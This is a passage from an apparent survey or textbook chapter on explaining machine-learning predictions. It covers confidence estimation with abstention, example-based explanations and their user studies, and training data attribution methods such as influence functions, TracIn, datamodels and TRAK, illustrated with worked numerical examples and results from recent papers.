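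For two classes with scores 1 and 0, the top class gets these probabilities:

| q | d | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 / (2 + 1) = 0.67 |
| 8 | 1 | 10 / (10 + 1) = 0.91 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 3.16 / (3.16 + 1) = 0.76 |
| any | 0 | 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.50 |

Ordinary softmax would give 0.73 in every row, because it uses only the scores. The new function reduces to softmax when d = 1 and 2 + q = e (about 2.718).

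Schmaltz combined the function with a rule for declining to answer. The rule uses held-out data to set minimum values for the probability and for a rescaled version of q, with the aim of at least 95 percent accuracy for each class. To test it, Schmaltz trained a small layer on top of the language model Phi-3.5-mini, keeping the model's own parameters fixed. One classifier learned sentiment from film reviews and was tested on Twitter messages. Another learned to separate true from false statements built from templates and was tested on 245 statements written by a language model.

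The table shows each method's accuracy on the inputs it answered, followed by the share of inputs it answered. The other methods answered whenever their estimated probability was at least 95 percent.

| Method | Film reviews | Twitter messages | True or false statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini's own probabilities | 93% of 98% | 78% of 96% | 84% of 97% |
| Added layer with softmax | 99% of 84% | 85% of 10% | 87% of 41% |
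| Added layer with a Bayesian method | 99% of 82% | 94% of 7% | 88% of 38% |
| SDM with the rule | 99% of 68% | 100% of under 2% | 100% of 12% |

On the shifted data, every other method fell short of 95 percent, some by a wide margin. For false statements, the layer with softmax was right only 40 percent of the time when it was confident enough to answer. The SDM rule avoided such mistakes, mostly by declining to answer. It answered 12 percent of the 245 statements, or about 29, which is too few to establish an error rate below 5 percent. It accepted no statement that was actually false. With a larger model, Mixtral 8x7B, it answered none of the statements.

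The comparison supports the claim that SDM confidence is more trustworthy at a fixed threshold. It doesn't show that SDM is better at picking out the safest answers, since a stricter threshold would make the other methods answer less often too.

Adding labelled examples after training can change q and d, and with them the model's confidence, but it can't correct a wrong label. In the 2021 vote, by contrast, new examples could change the answer. So the matches explain why the SDM model was confident or declined to answer, but not why it chose "positive" over "negative".

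### What the examples leave unexplained

As with the 2021 vote, an opaque network determines which examples are similar. When a nearest-neighbour wrapper box labels a comment toxic, users can tell that it did so because most of the closest training comments were toxic, but not why those comments were the closest.

Non-identifiable parameters remain a problem. In the 2021 vote, rescaling a network's hidden units could change which neighbours explained a prediction. If a wrapper box uses the rescaled vectors, its prediction can change too. The explanation is still faithful to that prediction, but both depend on a scale that did not affect the original network's predictions.

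Dodge (2022), in *Position*, argues that distance between examples is a weak basis for an explanation even when the features are readable. A small change in the features can change the prediction near a decision boundary but have no effect elsewhere. Important features may also be missing. For example, an insurer could justify a customer's price by pointing to another customer with a similar driving record, though the two might differ greatly in how much they drink.

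### Do examples help people?

Dodge's paper argues generally against explaining decisions by similar cases, partly on the basis of what people think of such explanations. Binns and colleagues compared four styles of written explanation and found that people judged decisions less fair when the explanation cited a similar case than when it described which changes would have altered the outcome. Dodge and colleagues found the same with predictions of whether defendants would reoffend. One participant objected that the program had compared a defendant with only 22 identical people, of whom barely half had reoffended.

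For 16 percent of the test cases, the explanation contradicted the model's decision, because fewer than half of the people with identical features had the label the model predicted. Dodge blames this on using similar cases to explain a model that doesn't compare cases, and accepts that such explanations are sound for nearest-neighbour models.

Su, Li and Lease's main reply is that none of the systems in the critical studies gave faithful explanations. They cite other research in which examples improved people's understanding and performance. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) also defends case-based models. Its example of the kind of explanation they can provide is that a bird is a clay-colored sparrow because its head and wing bars look like those of other clay-colored sparrows.

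The reply addresses the contradictions, because in a simple majority vote between two classes, most votes always support the prediction. It addresses the complaints about fairness less well. The participant who objected to 22 comparisons would have had the same objection, arguably with better reason, if the model had really used those 22 people. Su, Li and Lease haven't tested wrapper boxes with users either. They also accept Dodge's point that developers can't show examples from private training data.

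Dodge cites a study by van der Waa and colleagues in which explanations by example persuaded people to follow a system's advice even when it was wrong, and didn't improve their performance. But *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a survey that found user studies of explanations often give inconsistent results.

Two later studies are more favourable to examples. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses an experiment in which people tried to detect deceptive texts. Seeing two similar training examples reliably improved their decisions, and so did seeing LIME heat maps. However, heat maps that highlighted random words also helped, so better decisions don't prove that people learned anything from the content of an explanation.

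*Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) compares ordinary nearest neighbours with neighbours chosen to be more typical of their class. Non-experts shown the more typical neighbours were better at spotting wrong predictions and took 12.9 seconds per judgement instead of 15.7. Trust and satisfaction didn't change significantly, so people's opinions of an explanation were a poor measure of how much it helped them, as in the studies of attention maps.

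This result is a problem for models that predict through their neighbours. The examples that best help a person check an answer may not be the ones that produced it, and if a developer shows the more helpful ones, the explanation is no longer guaranteed to be faithful.

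## Which training examples caused a prediction?

Nearest-neighbour matching and wrapper boxes explain a prediction by training examples that resemble the input. But an example's similarity to the input doesn't show whether it changed what the model learned, and even very different examples can have a large effect. Training data attribution instead estimates how the output would differ if the model had trained without particular examples.

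A simple model shows the difference between a training example's similarity to a prediction and its effect on that prediction. Suppose the model always predicts the mean of its training data. Trained on 1, 2 and 6, it predicts 3. The training value most similar to this prediction is 2, followed by 1 and then 6. Retraining without 2 gives 3.5, without 1 gives 4, and without 6 gives 1.5, so the least similar value has the largest effect. If the data also contained a 3, removing it would not change the prediction.

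*Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models* (2026) points out that in language models, too, training on contrasting or otherwise dissimilar examples can reduce a model's loss (its error) on an input.

Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, give the usual definition:

influence of z = f(model trained on all the data) − f(model trained without z)

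Here f is any measurement of the model, such as its loss on one test sentence. In the example, the influence of 6 is 3 − 1.5 = 1.5. Measuring influence directly requires retraining the model once for each training example, which takes far too much compute when there are millions of them.

### The influence function

Statisticians have used influence functions since the 1970s to estimate the effect of removing an observation, and Koh and Liang applied them to neural networks in 2017. The derivation starts from a model whose parameters θ minimise the average loss L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ_i(θ) over n training examples. At the minimum, the gradient ∇L is zero.

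1. Reduce the weight of example z by a small amount ε, so that training minimises L − εℓ_z.
2. At the new minimum, ∇L must equal ε∇ℓ_z.
3. Moving the parameters by a small Δθ changes ∇L from zero to about HΔθ. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of L, which describes how the loss curves. So HΔθ ≈ ε∇ℓ_z, and Δθ ≈ εH⁻¹∇ℓ_z.
4. Each example has a weight of 1/n in the average, so removing z completely means setting ε to 1/n.

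The result is

θ without z ≈ θ + (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇ℓ_z(θ)

and the measurement f changes by about (1/n) ∇fᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ_z.

For the mean, the loss on a value z is ½(θ − z)², its gradient is θ − z, and H is 1. At θ = 3, the gradient for 6 is −3. The formula gives a shift of (1/3) × 1 × (−3) = −1, so the estimated prediction without 6 is 2.0, while the actual one is 1.5.

The error comes from using the curvature from before the example was removed. Removing one of three examples removes a third of the curvature, and dividing −1 by the remaining 2/3 gives the correct shift of −1.5. For a mean of n numbers, the estimate is always (n − 1)/n of the true shift. With 1,000 numbers, the estimate is 0.1 percent too small, and the ranking of the examples is correct for any n.

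### Why the estimate is worse for deep networks

Step 3 requires that training has reached a minimum and that the Hessian is invertible. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) note in *Under the Influence* that neural networks usually meet neither condition. Developers rarely train to convergence, and the loss is often flat in some directions and curves downwards in others.

The common remedy is damping, which adds a constant λ to the curvature in every direction. In the example with the mean, λ = 1 would halve the predicted shift and give 2.5, even further from 1.5. For neural networks, damping makes the calculation possible but changes what it estimates. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) summarises work by Bae and colleagues, who showed that practical influence functions can estimate something other than the effect of retraining without the example. Roughly, these functions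 estimate how the trained model would respond to a small change in the example's weight if the model had to stay close to its current state.

### Following the training run

Another approach is to estimate how each example changed the test loss during training. One step of gradient descent on example z, with learning rate η, changes the parameters by −η∇ℓ_z. The loss on a test example therefore changes by about −η ∇ℓ_test · ∇ℓ_z. If the two gradients point in similar directions, training on z reduced the test loss. TracIn, a method from 2020, adds up these products over checkpoints saved during training.

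This leaves out how later training alters the change. SGD-influence, from 2019, multiplies the change by (I − ηH) for every later step, where η is the learning rate and H is the curvature at that step. With a curvature of 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, each step keeps 90 percent of the change, so 12 percent remains after 20 steps. An example can therefore matter more if it comes late in training.

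Mlodozeniec and colleagues proved that if training lasts long enough and settles in a local minimum, the estimate from tracing an example's effect through the whole run approaches the influence function's estimate, except for a component along directions in which the loss is flat. Their other conditions are much weaker than the usual derivation's assumption that the loss has a single minimum. In a small regression task, the correlation between the two estimates reached about 0.9 late in training.

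In *How Faithful is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested how accurate these estimates are. They left an example out of one update, repeated the rest of the run, and measured the change in loss on another example. The largest correctable error came from the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes. SGD-influence describes plain gradient descent, but developers mostly use AdamW, which averages recent gradients and rescales each parameter's change. Deng and colleagues therefore derived a new formula for AdamW.

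The table shows how well each formula's ranking correlated with the measured effects (Spearman's ρ) at the highest and lowest learning rates.

| Model | SGD formula, highest rate | AdamW formula, highest rate | SGD formula, lowest rate | AdamW formula, lowest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network, handwritten digits | 0.075 | 0.205 | 0.715 | 0.786 |
| Convolutional network, handwritten digits | 0.015 | 0.090 | 0.526 | 0.791 |
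| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.372 | 0.734 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, instructions | 0.156 | 0.276 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

The new formula was better in every case, but its ranking for the convolutional network at the highest learning rate was still almost useless, despite a sixfold improvement. Both formulas use a straight line to approximate the effect on each update. The approximation is less accurate for larger steps, and the errors add up over the rest of the run, so estimates are worst for examples from early in training. Developers choose learning rates to get a good model, so they may not be able to use the rates at which attribution works best. Leaving an example out of one update is also a smaller change than never training on it.

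### Retraining on random subsets

Datamodels, introduced in 2022, involve retraining a model many times on random subsets of the data. Researchers then fit a score for each example so that the scores of the examples in a subset add up to the output of the model trained on that subset.

Suppose the training values are 1, 2 and 6. A model trained on 1 and 2 predicts 1.5, one trained on 1 and 6 predicts 3.5, and one trained on 2 and 6 predicts 4. If we score the values 0.5, 1 and 3 respectively, adding the scores of the two values used in training gives each prediction. For example, the scores for 2 and 6 add up to 1 + 3 = 4.

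These scores and the influence function estimate the effects of different changes to the training data. The scores correctly predict that replacing 6 with 1 in the pair 2 and 6 lowers the prediction by 2.5, whereas removing 6 from the full data lowers it by 1.5. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) emphasises that removing a document, changing its weight and changing the mixture of data are different interventions, and that an estimate for one doesn't justify a claim about another.

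TRAK (2023) avoids most of the retraining by using gradients compressed with random projections. Researchers still often use random subsets to test other methods, by computing the linear datamodeling score. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) uses a version of this score with 100 models, each trained on half of the data. For each subset, researchers add up the attribution scores of its examples, then check how well the ranking of these sums matches the ranking of the models' actual losses.

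### Approximating curvature in language models

The Hessian has a row and a column for every parameter. For a language model with 67 million parameters, which is tiny today, that makes about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ entries. Leaving it out reduces the influence function to the dot product of two gradients. But the same gradient moves the parameters 100 times as far in a direction where the loss curves 100 times less, so most methods keep some approximation of the curvature:

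- The Gauss-Newton approximation replaces second derivatives by products of gradients, GᵀG + λI, where each row of G is the gradient of one training example.
- Random projection shortens each gradient before this calculation. TRAK, LoGRA and TrackStar all do this.
- K-FAC treats each layer separately and builds its curvature from two small matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. A layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs then needs about 10 million numbers instead of 5.6 trillion. EK-FAC adds a correction to the strength of the curvature in each direction.

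Storage is also a difficulty, because answering many questions about a model requires storing a gradient for every training example. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) compress each gradient into a few short vectors and keep only the strongest directions of curvature. They applied it to a model with 70 billion parameters and 3.8 million fine-tuning examples.

### Removing the examples that rank highest

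The most direct test of an attribution method is to remove the examples it ranks highest and retrain the model. *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (2024) describes a version for images that counts how many of 100 correct predictions become wrong. Li and colleagues ran a similar test on GPT-2 with ten test passages. Removing the 128 highest-ranked of 232,585 training passages raised perplexity on the test passage by 0.87 on average. Removing the 128 lowest-ranked reduced it by 0.07, so the rise didn't come merely from having less data.

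Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, removed training sentences to study how language models learn grammar. A model should prefer "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves" to the same sentence ending in "herself", and it can learn such preferences partly from sentences that don't contain the construction. To find these sentences, they trained five small transformers on about 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia and used EK-FAC to calculate each sentence's influence on 15 grammatical phenomena. For each phenomenon, they set aside the sentences that contained it and removed the 60,000 most influential of the rest, about 2.5 percent of the data. Then they retrained the models from scratch and tested them on sentence pairs they had not used in the selection.

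Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than removing random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency. This held for all 15 phenomena in all five models, and the extra loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. The effect was also largely specific to each phenomenon. Removing the sentences selected for a phenomenon lowered accuracy on it by a median of 11.4 points, compared with 0.3 points for sentences selected for another phenomenon.

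Resemblance didn't explain the effect. Dai and colleagues also removed the 60,000 sentences ranked highest by BM25, a standard text-search formula that scores documents by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. Removing those sentences did less damage than removing the influential ones, even though their word similarity was about twice as high. For the five phenomena with enough examples, removing 60,000 sentences that contained the phenomenon also did less damage.

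The grammatical structure of the influential sentences was more informative, as they met some of the conditions that define the phenomenon at a median of 4.7 times the rate of random sentences. However, the largest losses mostly occurred for phenomena that the models had not learned well. Removing 60,000 sentences together also can't show what effect any one of them had.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, had much less success removing examples. They studied how fine-tuning teaches a model to decline questions that have no reliable answer, such as when artificial intelligence will take over the world. In four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, they used EK-FAC to choose the examples, again 2.5 percent of the data, that should most encourage or discourage this behaviour. Deleting these examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects,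 sometimes in the wrong direction.

Rewriting the answers in the same examples worked much better. The model declined to respond more often when the new answers were refusals, and less often when they were attempts to respond. These effects were larger than those of rewriting random examples, so the scores were useful for finding places where changing the data has a large effect. But this doesn't show that the original answers had caused the behaviour, because rewriting adds new information.

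A difference in training may explain the two studies' results. Dai and colleagues trained from scratch, so the sentences they removed could have been the model's main source for a rule. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned models that had already learned a great deal, and deleting a few fine-tuning examples leaves that earlier learning in place.

It also matters whether the intervention targets whole documents or individual tokens. Matlin and colleagues discuss an experiment by Coalson and colleagues on toxic output from a small language model. Removing the 10 percent of documents with the highest influence reduced toxicity by at most 10 percent. Removing half of the documents reduced it by 33 percent but made the model's perplexity 21 percent worse. Penalising about 2 percent of individual tokens during training reduced toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10 with little harm to fluency. The document scores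 had combined the influence of toxic passages with that of shared function words and isolated unusual tokens.

### Do influential examples contain what the model learned?

Someone who asks why a model predicts that Paris is the capital of France probably expects to see training sentences that mention Paris and France. Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether influence functions find such sentences in pretraining data. They trained GPT-2-style models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained others after removing every sentence they could find that contained a certain grammatical construction or fact. They kept only the test cases that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong, so that the removed sentences had affected the answer.

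Filtering usually worked for grammar. Some words, such as "anymore", normally need a negative context, as in "I'm not playing anymore". Filtering out sentences that contain such words in the right context lowered the largest model's accuracy on them from 86 to 54 percent, where guessing gives 50. Facts were harder to remove, with accuracy falling by only 3 to 4 points. Only 52 facts from one text collection and 261 from Wikipedia met the condition.

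Sindlinger and colleagues then ranked a sample of about 5 million sentences by how much more they influenced the correct test sentence than an incorrect version. They counted how many of the top ten contained the construction or fact. The best method's results for the largest models were:

- sentences with "there are" and a quantifier such as "few": 86 percent
- word order in questions, and words such as "anymore": up to 51 percent
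- reflexives such as "himself": 30 percent
- facts: 35 percent in one text collection and 26 percent in Wikipedia

K-FAC did best on grammar and TrackStar on facts, while the dot product without curvature was consistently weakest.

Many of the other sentences were still relevant. For "the boy hurt himself", an influential sentence might resemble "the boy hurt his knee". Sindlinger and colleagues count such a sentence as a miss, but Dai and colleagues found in experiments that removing related sentences can damage a model's grammar. A low percentage therefore doesn't prove that the attribution is wrong.

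The results for facts are more doubtful. In the Wikipedia model, only 19 percent of K-FAC's top ten sentences mentioned both parts of the fact, and 66 percent mentioned just one. In another count, 22 percent were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these fragments to a step that scales all gradients to the same length, which gives a single name in a short text more weight. They trained each model only once, so they couldn't check how much the results depend on chance.

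The properties people can recognise in a training example may also fail to explain its influence on a model. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) examines training examples that make a model misbehave more generally. A language model rated the examples on properties such as overconfidence, harmfulness and how clearly wrong the advice was. Overconfidence and wrongness correlated only moderately with influence, and choosing training data by these ratings changed the model's behaviour less than choosing it by influence.

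### Why benchmarks disagree about text search

BM25 does not use the model, but it found sentences with reflexives perfectly in Sindlinger and colleagues' test, presumably because the query contained a word like "himself". It did worse than the best influence method on facts. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) cite two other benchmarks in which BM25 beat gradient methods at finding the source of a fact and one in which it lost.

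To find out why, they fine-tuned a language model with 4 billion parameters on invented facts, so they knew exactly which documents had taught it each fact. They then varied one property of the data at a time. In one task, the model learned that certain made-up functions always return the same value. With one document per function, TRAK found about 90 percent of the right documents and EK-FAC found 70 percent. With 50 documents per function, TRAK found less than 10 percent and EK-FAC found 45 percent. TRAK found almost none of the right documents when they added documents that copied the format of the test question but concerned an irrelevant function.

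BM25, a text search method, did well throughout because each function had a unique name. Benchmarks with distinctive names and many documents per fact will therefore favour text search. Methods that use the model itself should have the advantage when misleading documents share the question's distinctive words.

Yu and colleagues traced much of the gradient methods' weakness to two details of the calculation. First, a document's score is an average over all its tokens, although only a few state the fact. Second, the usual loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct token, and the gradient of this loss contains a factor of 1 − p. If the model has learned a fact well and gives the answer a probability of 0.99, this factor reduces that token's contribution to a hundredth. The gradient of the alternative loss −ln(p/(1 − p)) doesn't contain the factor.

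With 50 documents per function and misleading documents added, the plain dot product of gradients found 1 percent of the right documents. Averaging only the ten highest-scoring tokens raised this to 30 percent, using only the new loss raised it to 35 percent, and combining the two raised it to 100 percent. The new loss also helped in a retraining test on real facts. Removing the documents that TRAK ranked highest reduced accuracy by 8 percent without the new loss and by 40 percent with it. Selecting the top tokens made little difference in this test, so it may work better for invented facts than for real ones.

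Benchmarks also differ in what they count as correct. If 50 documents teach the same fact, removing one of them hardly changes the prediction, so a method that accurately predicts the effect of single removals should give each a low score. On a benchmark where the correct answers are the documents stating the fact, those low scores would count as errors.

Li and colleagues measured resemblance by using a language model to rate, from 1 to 5, how relevant the top training example was for each of 1,000 queries to a model with 7 billion parameters. They measured effect separately, by training the 7-billion-parameter model for one more step on the retrieved examples and recording how much the probability of the original answer rose. This increase is called the tail-patch score.

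| Method | Relevance | Tail-patch score |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the model's internal vectors | 2.83 | 0.144 |
| LoGRA | 2.49 | 0.546 |
| LoRIF | 3.04 | 0.986 |

The examples found by similarity search looked more relevant than LoGRA's but had about a quarter of the effect. LoRIF and LoGRA both gave a high rank to one training example in which the assistant adds a disclaimer and then writes a discriminatory monologue. This example ranked first for many queries on other sensitive subjects, such as verbal abuse and legal negligence, but similarity search didn't retrieve it for those queries. Li and colleagues suggest that the model had learned a general pattern of adding a disclaimer and then complying.

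The tail-patch score favours gradient methods because it measures the effect of one more training step, which the product of two gradients approximates. It also measures an example's effect on the finished model, which may differ from its effect during the original training. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) therefore adds a check by retraining from scratch. Removing the examples chosen by its own gradient-based method raised the loss more than removing those chosen by BM25 or TrackStar, which agrees with the tail-patch results.

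### Is there a single right answer?

Attribution by retraining avoids one kind of non-uniqueness. It is defined only in terms of the data and the output, so equivalent sets of parameters give the same attribution. The exact influence function has the same advantage. Suppose we store the mean as θ = 2φ. The gradient for 6 doubles to −6 and the curvature quadruples to 4, so φ shifts by (1/3) × (−6)/4 = −0.5 and the prediction by −1, as before. A plain dot product of gradients doesn't divide by the curvature, so rescaling a network's units can change which examples rank highest, as it can with nearest neighbours. Damping also makes the influence function depend on the scale, because λ stays the same when the scale changes.

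However, retraining a network on identical data gives a different model, because networks start from random parameters and process the data in random order. Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that influence functions often seem to mispredict the effect of removing a single example because that effect is tiny compared with the variation between training runs. Suppose removing an example changes the average output by 0.01, while outputs vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5. To make the difference twice its standard error, we would need 20,000 runs with the example and 20,000 without it. If removing a group of examples changed the average output by 1, two runs of each kind would be enough, which is one reason researchers remove groups.

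One proposal is to ask how a training example changes the distribution of a model's outputs over many training runs. In a small regression task, the removal that most changed this distribution barely moved the average output but made the outputs much more variable. Removing a different example changed the average most. So even with unlimited retraining, the most influential example can depend on how one summarises the runs.

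Estimated scores also vary between training runs. *f-INE* (2025) describes a method whose scores, relative to their size, varied 64 percent less across three runs than those of LESS, an established gradient method. Stable scores help describe a training procedure, but a user usually wants to know about one particular model. For that purpose, a replay of the model's training with the same starting point and data order, as in Deng and colleagues' experiments, is more relevant.

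Averaging can't remove the ambiguity that redundant examples create. If either of two copies is enough to teach the model an answer, the effects of removing them don't identify one copy as the cause. The same problem arises with two parallel pathways in a network.

Different attribution methods also rank training examples differently. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on seven language models with up to 8 billion parameters, each fine-tuned separately on five datasets. The methods used gradients, the model's internal states, embeddings from other models, or word overlap. Rankings from gradient methods had a negligible correlation with rankings from embedding methods. Schoenegger and Roth also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank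 higher, a test in which random guessing is right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75 percent only between methods of the same kind. Between methods of different kinds, it exceeded 65 percent only for word overlap and embeddings.

Gradient methods with and without curvature had almost no rank correlation on average, yet each predicted the other's choices well. Schoenegger and Roth conclude that methods can agree on pairs of documents without agreeing on the full ranking. This is puzzling, since a ranking consists of such pairs. The reason may be that they fitted their predictor separately for each test example and let its coefficient be negative, so it could perfectly predict a completely reversed ranking. If the two methods agreed on some test examples and ranked the documents in opposite orders on others, the correlations would cancel out in the average.

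These patterns were similar across models and datasets, so they are unlikely to be a quirk of one experiment. Some of the disagreement is expected, because word overlap and embeddings measure how similar examples are, while gradients estimate a training example's effect on the prediction. When two methods estimate the same effect, retraining the model could show which is more accurate, but Schoenegger and Roth did not include this test.
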